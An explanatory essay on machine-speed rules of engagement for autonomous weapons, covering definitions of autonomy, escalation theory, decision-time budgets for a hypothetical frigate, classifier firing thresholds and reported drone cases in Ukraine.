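# Machine-Speed Rules of Engagement and the Control of Escalation

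## What rules of engagement, autonomy and escalation mean

Rules of engagement are the orders that state when, where, against whom and with what force a military unit may act. Usually an officer compares the situation with the orders and decides whether to fire. Armed forces can also have a machine make that comparison and fire within seconds, without a new human decision, once a target meets conditions that a commander approved beforehand. This saves time but raises concerns about escalation, which is the growth of a fight past limits that at least one side took seriously.

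A hypothetical frigate is escorting tankers through a strait during a crisis between two states that are not yet at war. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. The ship's radar picks up a contact 24 kilometres away, flying low over the water, closing at 300 metres per second and not answering radio calls. It could be an anti-ship missile, a fighter whose pilot has orders to test the crew's nerves, or a target drone that has strayed from an exercise. To be safe, the frigate must hit the contact at least 3 kilometres away, and the contact will reach that point in 70 seconds. Detection and tracking take 20 of those seconds and the interceptor's flight takes another 10, which leaves 40 seconds of decision time. If the radar first picks up the contact at 15 kilometres, the decision time falls to 10 seconds.

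The captain can risk the ship by spending those seconds finding out what the contact is, or let the ship's combat system fire by itself and risk a wrong engagement. A wrong engagement is an attack on something that was not a threat, and in this strait it might also be the first shot between the two navies. With ten seconds and several contacts at once, the ship is fighting at machine speed, a pace too fast for a human to judge each action before it happens.

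### Who may fire, and on whose authority

Governments and senior headquarters issue rules of engagement, and each level of command passes them down, often adding its own restrictions. The rules may be a standing directive, an annex to a plan or a message to a single ship. The Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement, which the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published in 2009 as a drafting guide for any state, includes a long list of model rules. Planners pick the ones they want and fill in the blanks.

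Rules of engagement are separate from the law of armed conflict, though people often confuse the two. The law binds every party to a conflict, whatever its orders. Rules of engagement cannot override it, but governments use them to prohibit many lawful actions for political reasons. A captain may be legally entitled to fire on an aircraft but have orders not to, because the government wants to avoid that fight. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) lists the two separately, requiring people who authorise or operate such weapons to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and the rules of engagement.

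Under many rules of engagement, either a hostile act (an attack under way) or hostile intent (evidence that an attack is imminent) may permit a unit to defend itself. The public part of the US Standing Rules of Engagement, which dates from 2005, makes unit self-defence the commander's obligation as well as a right, and an "imminent" attack under those rules need not be immediate. Hostile intent is harder to establish than a hostile act because it means predicting an attack from signs such as course and speed, a fire-control radar lock, radio silence or the other government's recent announcements. Allies do not all interpret these signs the same way or agree on how far self-defence extends.

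Governments keep the authority to fire high in the chain of command when one shot could carry more political meaning than anyone on the spot can see. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND study of escalation, describes such a case from NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia. Planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in the campaign as a major escalation. The case for moving authority lower is that some decisions, like the frigate's, must be made within 40 seconds, which is too little time to consult a ministry. A delegated rule moves authority below even junior officers. It is a rule of engagement that a machine applies itself, within conditions a commander set in advance.

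### Who picks the target

A weapon that can apply such a rule is an autonomous weapon system. The Department of Defense defines this as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if it tracks and prioritizes them and times the shot. The department interprets "selected" fairly narrowly, so choosing a particular flotilla counts but choosing a type of ship does not.

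By the department's definition, the frigate's weapon is autonomous when it fires under the delegated rule, even though a human wrote every condition. A commander who approves fire on anything low, fast, closing and silent has described a class of objects, but nobody has selected the specific contact on the radar. The group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, took the same position in its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, where a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

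The Pentagon's definition of autonomy does not require artificial intelligence. A fixed list of if-then conditions is enough, provided the machine picks the target. Some writers instead keep the word "autonomous" for machines that learn and adapt, and call the rest automated. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, adopts a version of that split from the scholar Heather Roff, in which automated systems carry out pre-programmed, repeatable tasks. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that the Pentagon's definition covers missile-interception systems that are decades old, and even landmines (which the department excludes from its directive by a separate clause). They find it too broad for most purposes. The breadth seems right for questions of escalation, because a government that has just lost an aircraft has little reason to care whether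 the software that shot it down could learn.

The other common vocabulary describes the human's place in a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, an officer on the frigate approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the officer neither approves engagements nor supervises them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first arrangement roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which let operators break off an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervised defence of a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack is familiar enough that the Pentagon exempts it from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

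The right label depends on how the crew uses the machine as well as on the machine itself. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The frigate's crew could make the same change from one watch to the next, and nobody outside the ship would see a difference.

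Governments still disagree over the definitions. The UN group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chairman told a United Nations preparatory committee. AFP, in The Express Tribune (2026), reported that 128 countries backed the text. The agreed wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". They object that this phrase excludes very little, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that it regards the characterisation as purely descriptive.

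American usage is also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. As of early October, the department does not appear to have published a replacement. Bloomberg journalists read the revised US targeting doctrine and reported, in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that it describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. In the same story, a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

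### Up the ladder and off to the side

The best-known image of escalation is the 44-rung ladder that Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described in *On Escalation* (1965). More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn also distinguished three ways to escalate, which The Forge lists as increasing intensity, widening the area and compounding escalation. Compounding means opening a separate fight, for instance by attacking an opponent's ally.

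Later writers mostly distinguish two directions of escalation. Vertical escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity, such as the use of heavier weapons or attacks on more valuable targets. Horizontal escalation is its spread to new places, domains or states. *Back to the Brink*, from HCSS, a strategic-studies institute in The Hague, describes it as a sidestep off the ladder. If the frigate shoots down a drone, the other navy could escalate vertically by firing a salvo of anti-ship missiles, or horizontally by launching a cyberattack on the port where the tankers load or seizing a merchant ship in another sea. One act can do both, as Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign did in the First World War when it made the war at sea far more violent and brought the United States in.

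Morgan and colleagues count an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope as escalation only when it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. In their example from 1945, the first great firebombing raid on Tokyo did more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. American submarines destroyed Japan's merchant shipping and with it the economy, but no single sinking changed the terms of the conflict.

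Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and Richard Smoke's *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977) explain why some thresholds hold. Both describe salient limits, which are unspoken lines that stand out clearly enough for opponents to stop at them without negotiating. A border can be such a limit, as can the difference between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to The Forge's summary of Smoke, these limits are discrete and objective, both sides understand them, and escalation means crossing one, however small the act.

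Morgan and colleagues are less confident that the two sides see the same lines. They argue that thresholds exist in the minds of the participants, so one that matters greatly to one side may be invisible to the other. Sometimes a side does not know its own threshold. American leaders, for example, could not say in advance how they would respond to the destruction of US satellites. The disagreement matters because a commander can plan around a limit that both sides recognise, but may discover one that they don't only by crossing it.

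The RAND study also classifies escalation by intent. In deliberate escalation, a combatant raises the stakes on purpose, either for direct advantage or to send a signal. In inadvertent escalation, a combatant acts intentionally but does not expect the opponent to see the act as escalatory, as with the Tomahawks over Bosnia. Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a crew bombing the wrong target or straying over a border. Morgan and colleagues also attribute it to leaders' failure to set appropriate rules of engagement, a cause that bears directly on delegated rules. They recommend deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds on all sides against inadvertent escalation, and training, discipline and sound rules against accidents.

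A shot fired under a delegated rule can cause either inadvertent or accidental escalation. The escalation is inadvertent if the frigate's system shoots down the sort of surveillance drone that the commander meant the rule to cover, and the other government treats this as an act of war. It is accidental if the system shoots down a fighter that the commander never meant the rule to cover. In both cases, the other government sees that it has lost an aircraft.

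*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, acknowledges that incidents can escalate a crisis but finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is a good reason to treat the frigate's mistake as an escalation within a crisis in which people still have decisions to make, and to ask how much it limits those decisions.

### What predictable control requires

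Morgan and colleagues doubt that anyone can control escalation in the ordinary sense, because every party to a conflict can influence it, so they write about managing it instead. Predictable control is a narrower aim. It means that commanders can foresee which actions their forces will take and can stop or change those actions in time.

The first requirement is to foresee the action. For a delegated rule, the commander must know both the conditions, such as "low, fast, closing and silent", and what else in that strait meets them on an ordinary day.

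Commanders must also foresee the reply, at least roughly, to judge whether the action is worth allowing. A convenient measure is reaction strength, the intensity of a response divided by the intensity of the action it answers. A value of 1 is a reply in kind. If the frigate's staff rate the loss of a drone at 1 and a missile attack on a ship at 5, a navy that answers the loss with such an attack has a reaction strength of 5. The measure's weakness is its scale, which puts numbers on subjective thresholds. The Serbian leadership would presumably have scored the Tomahawk strike well above anything NATO's planners had in mind.

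A human must also be able to stop the weapon. The Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or obtain further input from an operator. For a single shot, the key measure is the override window, the time between a machine's announced decision and the last moment at which a human can stop it. If the frigate's system announces its target and then holds fire for 10 of the 40 seconds, and nobody can call the interceptor back after launch, the override window is 10 seconds. If the system doesn't hold fire at all, there is no window, and the officer goes from being on the loop to being out of it.

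## How rules are delegated to a machine and how much time this saves

The override window comes near the end of a longer sequence, which starts when the frigate's radar picks up a contact. The crew must detect the contact, track it, identify it, judge whether it is hostile, authorise a shot, fire, and assess the result. Armed forces call this the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. The time a delegated rule saves depends on which of these steps the machine performs.

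### From first contact to shot

Detection means picking out an echo from the clutter of the waves. Tracking joins several echoes into a path with a course, speed and height, which takes a few seconds because a single echo could be a wave crest or a flock of birds. To identify the contact, the crew compares its track with known flight plans and checks for a reply from a transponder, the device that friendly and civil aircraft use to answer an electronic query.

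The next two steps depend on the rules of engagement. An officer judges whether the contact is committing a hostile act or showing hostile intent. Someone with the authority to fire then decides whether the orders permit a shot and whether a shot is wise. After firing, the crew checks whether the contact is still flying and decides whether to fire again.

Computers took over the early steps decades ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, traces the change to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the fear of atomic air attack that followed. By the late 1950s, an American air-defence network called SAGE could combine reports from distant radars into tracks and show operators which defences were within range, and the operators then ordered the attack.

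A delegated rule settles in advance what counts as hostile and when firing is authorised, so a single check that takes a fraction of a second replaces two human judgements. Delegation also removes some discretion. Rules of engagement often permit a shot without requiring it, so an officer can decide that a lawful, authorised shot is still a bad idea, whereas a system in automatic operation fires whenever the rule permits.

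Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, treats such arrangements as a distribution of decision rights and argues that armed forces should explicitly consider which of these rights to give to "non-human entities". For example, the frigate's combat system could have the right to track and rank contacts but not to fire.

Alberts also warns that commanders usually believe their chosen arrangement is working as designed even when their forces are using a different one, though he bases this on case studies and anecdotes. For example, a captain may think the officers are judging each contact when they are pressing "approve" whenever the machine recommends it, which shifts the decision right to the machine without anyone having chosen to delegate it.

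### Manual, supervised and automatic settings

Existing defences let their crews choose how much of the sequence to hand over to the machine. The best-known examples are Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence. According to CNAS, both have had an automatic mode since the 1980s for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. Both can also return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

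P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) describes four Aegis modes. In semi-automatic mode, operators work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what. In "automatic special", they set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to apply them. In automatic mode, the system keeps the operators informed but works without them, and in "casualty" mode it does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews write "doctrine statements" in advance, which pair a description of a threat with a response, and can activate different statements as the situation changes.

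Patriot offers a simpler choice between two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and an operator orders the launch, which keeps a human "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies use as a ship's last defence, can search, track and fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The crew can also withhold permission to fire. The gun's short range leaves little time for supervision, since a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds.

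Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, such as Israel's Trophy, have even less time. Their radar detects an incoming rocket or missile, a computer calculates whether it will hit, and the system fires a countermeasure if it will. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at an average of 250 metres per second arrives in 0.4 seconds, too soon for a crew member to approve the countermeasure. The crew instead decides when to switch the system on, based for example on whether friendly infantry are too close to the vehicle.

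### Turning an order into conditions

Suppose the frigate's orders include the sentence "Until the convoy clears the strait, shoot down any missile attacking the frigate or the tankers." An officer would understand this immediately, but a machine needs quantities that its sensors can measure. A programmer might supply the following, all of which are assumptions.

| Part of the rule | Condition the machine checks | What remains uncertain |
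|---|---|---|
| Type of contact | Flying above 250 m/s and below 50 m, with no friendly or civil transponder reply | Fighters can fly the same way, and transponders fail |
| Area | Within 28 km of the frigate and outside the other state's airspace | The two states may disagree about the border |
| Time | From 06:00 to 14:00, unless the captain switches the rule off | The governments may agree a truce at 09:00 |
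| Behaviour | Closing, on a path that passes within 500 m of the frigate or a tanker | A pilot who is testing the crew may turn away late |
| Confidence | Six seconds of steady tracking and a score of at least 0.95 for "missile" | Today's contacts may differ from those in the tests |
| Permitted weapon | No more than two interceptors per contact, and no fire at the launcher | The opponent may still treat the shot as an attack |

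CNAS describes three of these limits in American autonomous weapons, which engage only the classes of target coded into them and search only within a set area for a set time. The limits worked well for CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine, because little else could have met the conditions. Its logic excluded surface ships, there was nothing civilian at that depth, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were.

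The same limits did not reassure the Pentagon about LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to hunt for missile launchers on land. It could fly about 110 kilometres and then search an area of about 160 square kilometres. It passed its tests, but officials worried that it would attack the wrong targets, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer, and they never fielded it. The frigate's strait, with its airliners, patrol aircraft and drones, seems more like the LOCAAS case than an empty stretch of deep ocean.

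Hostile intent is the hardest part to convert into conditions. A missile on a collision course is already a hostile act, and geometry can largely establish that. But a fighter pilot can fly straight at the frigate and turn away at six kilometres, and until the turn the track looks exactly like an attack. The programmer could add another sign, such as a fire-control radar locking on to the ship, but a pilot who only wants to frighten the crew can lock on too.

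A human officer faces the same ambiguity but can also use information that the ship's sensors don't measure. The officer may know that the two foreign ministers spoke last night, or that the same pilot made the same pass on Tuesday. Staff could give the machine some of this information as a "crisis level" from 1 to 5, with stricter conditions for firing when relations are calm. Somebody would have to update the number whenever the politics changed, and the machine would use the old one until they did.

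Delegating only the response to missiles already in flight, and leaving judgements of intent to humans, can reduce the problem. The ship then can't automatically stop an aircraft before it launches a missile. A government that fears an unwanted war more than losing the first exchange may accept this limit.

### Fixed rules and trained classifiers

The speed and altitude limits in the table are fixed if-then rules. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot work largely this way, according to an April 2026 paper by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group). Engineers can in principle specify the output for every input and trace the cause of a bad result afterwards. But a system following a fixed rule will fire on a friendly fighter as consistently as on a missile if both meet the rule's conditions.

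A trained classifier, by contrast, learns from many labelled examples which patterns separate one class from another. This is useful for targets that nobody can describe simply, such as a truck under trees. ARI is concerned that performance can drop sharply and without warning when conditions differ from the training data. It gives the example of a model trained on aerial images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany. The model may still assign high confidence to its wrong answers.

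CNAS is more hopeful about AI. It cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half the civilian casualties US forces caused, and humans made most of those errors. A better classifier could prevent some of these mistakes. Both arguments can be right, because a classifier may outperform people in familiar conditions and fail badly in unfamiliar ones.

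The frigate's rule combines the two methods. A classifier produces the "missile" score, and an if-then rule compares it with 0.95. The sharp threshold makes the rule look more exact than it is. A score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against the kinds of contact that appear in the strait.

### Signing for decisions in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal document for such delegations, called an advance control directive. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. A commander would similarly record what an autonomous system may do when humans cannot intervene, and would remain responsible for it.

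Most of the work comes before the directive is signed. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and operational experts would run the system through simulations, slowing fast engagements enough for people to examine each decision. The directive would then describe the system, the conditions it assumes, the missions it covers, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for what. During the mission, the machine would compare its surroundings with those assumptions and keep a record for the commander. On the frigate, a sudden increase in civilian flights could be a reason to suspend the rule.

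The medical precedent also provides the best argument against relying on such documents. Devitt reports extensive evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and patients cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. War is probably no easier to foresee. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine will keep following the agreement. This makes the machine more likely to obey, but the commander may still have agreed to the wrong thing.

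Devitt also argues that consent based on partial or misleading information is invalid. A captain who signs after seeing only successful tests has not made an informed decision, however carefully the lawyers have drafted the directive. She claims that where an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification so that others can examine it, but she does not claim that every such weapon is acceptable.

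### The time budget

The frigate's decision time comes from a short formula:

decision time = (detection range − last acceptable intercept range) / threat speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a sea-skimming missile. A common approximation for a radar's horizon, in kilometres, is 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with both heights in metres. If the frigate's antenna is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it at 27.6 kilometres.

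In this example, the crew must stop the missile at least 5 kilometres away, tracking takes 6 seconds, and the interceptor needs 5 seconds to reach the 5-kilometre point. These assumptions replace the rougher numbers from the first encounter. The missile must cross 22.6 kilometres before the crew's last chance to hit it.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to cross 22.6 km | 75.3 s | 25.1 s |
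| Tracking time | 6 s | 6 s |
| Interceptor flight time | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision time | 64.3 s | 14.1 s |

The faster missile is three times as fast but leaves less than a quarter of the decision time, because tracking and interceptor flight still take 11 seconds. If the missile flew at about 2,050 metres per second, these two steps would take up all the available time. The formula also assumes the best case for the crew, in which the radar detects the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon and one interceptor is enough.

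A delegated rule saves almost all of the decision time, but the ship may not need it. If interceptors average 1,000 metres per second and the crew needs 2 seconds after each intercept to see whether it worked, an automatic system has time for five successive shots against the slower missile. If a human takes 10 seconds to approve the first shot and the machine handles the rest, the ship still has time for four.

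Against the faster missile, the automatic system gets two shots, and the second interceptor meets the missile at 5.2 kilometres. A human has 14 seconds to authorise a shot, but a pause of even one second would push the second intercept inside the 5-kilometre limit, and the ship would lose its second shot. This makes the case for delegation stronger than it looks from the decision time alone.

Better sensors can also give officers more time to think. Alberts describes the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that lets ships share sensor data and engage targets beyond their own line of sight. If a second ship or an aircraft detected the missile 20 kilometres earlier, the frigate would gain 67 seconds against the slower missile and 22 against the faster one. Both gains exceed the entire decision time that the delegated rule could save. However, the extra sensor may be expensive,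 unavailable or the first thing the opponent attacks.

The time available to decide has varied widely in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement has fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at ships since late 2023. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who then commanded US naval forces in the region, told CBS's *60 Minutes* in February 2024 that a captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot at an incoming ballistic missile. That is close to the frigate's 14 seconds, though partly by coincidence, because a ballistic missile arrives from high above the horizon.

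In January 2024, CNN reported that a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have been about five seconds from the ship. A propeller-driven drone is much slower, and at an assumed 50 metres per second the frigate's formula gives the crew more than seven minutes. The Red Sea experience is therefore good evidence that some threats leave only seconds to respond, but it does little to support automatic fire against every airborne threat.

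### How a salvo uses up the time

The table gives the time for a single missile. If eight arrive together and one officer must approve a response to each, the officer has an average of 8 seconds per missile at the slower speed and 1.8 seconds at the faster one. If each approval takes 10 seconds, the officer can approve six engagements against the slower missiles before time runs out, or one against the faster ones. The remaining missiles get through even if the frigate has an interceptor ready for each.

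Spreading the attack out may not help the crew much. If a new missile appears every g seconds and each approval takes h seconds, with h longer than g, a queue forms. Approval for missile number k comes h + (k − 1)(h − g) seconds after the crew has a usable track of it. With a missile every 6 seconds and 10 seconds per approval, the delay grows by 4 seconds with each missile. The first approval to miss its deadline is the fifteenth against the slower missiles and the third against the faster ones.

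An attacker can lengthen the officer's queue by adding cheap drones or decoys that the officer must also examine. More officers would shorten the queue, unless they all need the same captain's permission. The officer could also approve several tracks at once. Approving eight tracks together would keep the engagement semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, but it would give the officer only one chance to notice that one of them is an airliner.

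Automation removes the queue for human approval, but the frigate can still guide only a limited number of interceptors at once and carries a limited supply. If the opponent sends cheap drones to trigger the delegated rule, faster decisions may use up that supply sooner.

### Speed that physics requires

Some engagements happen too fast for a human to decide whether to fire. Active protection on vehicles is the clearest case, and a salvo of fast missiles at short range comes close. A commander who does not delegate these decisions to a machine can only accept the hit or change the situation beforehand, by adding sensors or keeping the ship farther away.

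The need for speed depends on the threat. The frigate may need automatic fire against a 900-metre-per-second missile but not against a slow drone. Its computer already measures range and speed, so the rule could allow automatic fire only when the calculated decision time falls below a set number of seconds, adjusted for the number of contacts. A captain who switches the whole system to automatic because one threat is fast also delegates decisions that there is still time to make.

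### Delegation when the link fails

Lost communications create a different problem, because a human may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision to the machine. ARI considers this the strongest operational case for removing humans from the immediate loop, since a machine that depends on its link stops working when an opponent jams the link. It also points out that nobody can recall a machine operating without a link if something goes wrong.

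The war in Ukraine has made this a daily concern. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described jamming devices all along the front that cut the connection between drones and their pilots. One Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, told Reuters he could not have struck what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI-assisted targeting. According to Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, such guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 for short-range quadcopters and in 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

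Most of this technology takes over after a human has chosen the target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to the defence ministry, the drone compares the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images to find its position without satellite navigation, then switches from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concludes that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. Jamming can thus force an army to delegate the final seconds of guidance while a human still chooses what to hit.

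An analyst in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that Ukraine's Hornet drone can select its own target even without a connection. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test two years earlier. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then searched an assigned area, set to destroy whatever their recognition software found. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

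There is little evidence for that test. There is no video of the attack, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said that a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack had prevented wider use, but that officials were discussing whether to relax it. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their own communications link, so the test showed what they could do without one but not that jamming had made autonomy necessary.

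A better-documented case comes from the Russian side. *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (Meduza, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation into an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that an operator had programmed the drones to fly to a location, where each selected its final target by itself. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none in the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators also recovered stored terrain images and code that they said showed which objects the drones could recognise.

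The investigators work for one side of the war, but photographs taken by the newspaper's reporters also support their case. They show Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of two other drones. The minicomputers cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia doesn't sell them in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that they are available through resale markets. Cost and export rules are evidently weak barriers to this kind of delegation.

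Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and that one drone misjudged its path and exploded near people running for shelter. He argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. The classifier's category described only an object's appearance, not whether it was a lawful target or who was standing nearby.

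The missing antennas also matter for the argument from jamming, because the builders had given these drones no link to jam. This protected them but meant that nobody could recall them, even if the airwaves were clear. The Pentagon had faced a related choice with LOCAAS, where a data link could have eased its worries but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

### Speed as a competitive preference

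Armed forces also want speed even when physics and jamming don't require them to delegate decisions to machines. The usual argument is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage. Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) reported that Chinese military academics had speculated about a "battlefield singularity", in which combat moves too quickly for human decisions. Devitt finds the same desire for speed in the defence industry, which promotes "kill chain acceleration".

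The advantage can be real, but it doesn't set a deadline the way an incoming missile does. A petrol station does not move, so the attackers at Zaporizhzhia could have taken all day to choose their target. For a slow or stationary target, a planner should be able to say what would be lost if a human took another minute.

A Ukrainian interceptor for Shahed drones, the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers, suggests that human approval need not slow an interception much. Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region* quotes the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that the technology automates 95% of the interception. The operator still selects the target and gives the command to engage, and the machine then does the flying and homing. The figure comes from an official promoting the system, but the division of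 labour makes sense because much of the time in an interception goes into work other than judging hostility and authorising the shot.

ARI wants the law to distinguish necessary speed from merely desirable speed. It proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exemptions for time-critical defences and waivers for operational commanders. The frigate's crew could meet that minimum for one fast missile by giving up the second shot, but could not meet it for eight arriving together.

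A force may need to automate because of the weapons its opponent chooses. Small Wars Journal argues that if one force fields swarms that attack without human approval, its opponents will feel compelled to automate their defences. The frigate's captain has 64 seconds while the other navy uses slower missiles, but would have only 14 if that navy bought faster ones to gain an advantage.

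## How delegated rules produce wrong engagements

Evidence of what a contact is emerges gradually. After the first few seconds of tracking, a pilot may turn away or answer the radio, or another ship may recognise the aircraft. A ship that fires early does so without that evidence.

In the time budget's slower-missile case, the frigate has a usable track when the contact is 25.8 kilometres away, and under a rule to fire immediately it launches then. It could wait until the contact is 6.5 kilometres away, because the contact covers another 1.5 kilometres while the interceptor flies out to the 5-kilometre line. If the contact is actually a fighter whose pilot means to turn away at 10 kilometres, the pilot survives if the ship waits and probably dies if it doesn't. If the pilot turns at 6 kilometres instead, the fighter still looks like a missile at the deadline, so waiting can't help.

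A machine could also use its speed to decide later. It can watch the contact until it is 6.5 kilometres away, while an officer who takes 10 seconds must start deciding at 9.5 kilometres. But a ship that waits that long has time for only one shot. A captain who doubts that one interceptor will be enough has good reason to launch early, on less evidence.

### How sure the ship needs to be

How much evidence is enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_F the cost of a wrong engagement and C_M the cost of a missed threat. Firing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding fire is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Firing is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_F is less than p × C_M, which rearranges to:

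p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a wrong engagement and a missed threat are equally harmful, the ship should fire when p, the probability that the contact is a threat, exceeds 0.5. If the risk of escalation makes a wrong engagement four times as harmful as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 0.8. If a missed threat is four times as harmful as a wrong engagement, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the ship should fire at some contacts that are probably harmless.

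The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse one error must be than the other to justify a given threshold. The frigate's rule requires a score of 0.95. If that score is a true probability, the threshold implies that a wrong engagement is 19 times as bad as a missed missile. A captain who chose 0.95 because it sounded careful may not agree with that ratio.

This simplified model assumes that correct decisions do no harm, that the interceptor always works and that the ship can't wait for more evidence. A last-ditch gun such as Phalanx raises the threshold for firing. If the two mistakes would otherwise do equal harm and the gun stops half of the missiles that get past the interceptors, C_M halves and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so the ship can hold fire in more cases.

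### The same alarm in a crisis and in a war

The probability that a flagged contact is hostile depends on both the classifier and how common hostile contacts are. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of hostile contacts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 contacts.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
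|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |

The classifier's accuracy is the same in every row. In a tense strait where 1 contact in 1,000 is hostile, more than nine in ten of its alarms are wrong, while in a battle where half the contacts are hostile, almost every alarm is right. With a firing threshold of 0.8, an alarm justifies a shot only if at least about 1 contact in 26 is hostile. To justify a shot in the strait, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 4,000, which is 40 times lower than its current rate.

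The frigate's 0.95 score has the same problem. If engineers checked the scores in trials where half the contacts were missiles, a contact that scores 0.95 in the quiet strait has only about a 2% chance of being a missile.

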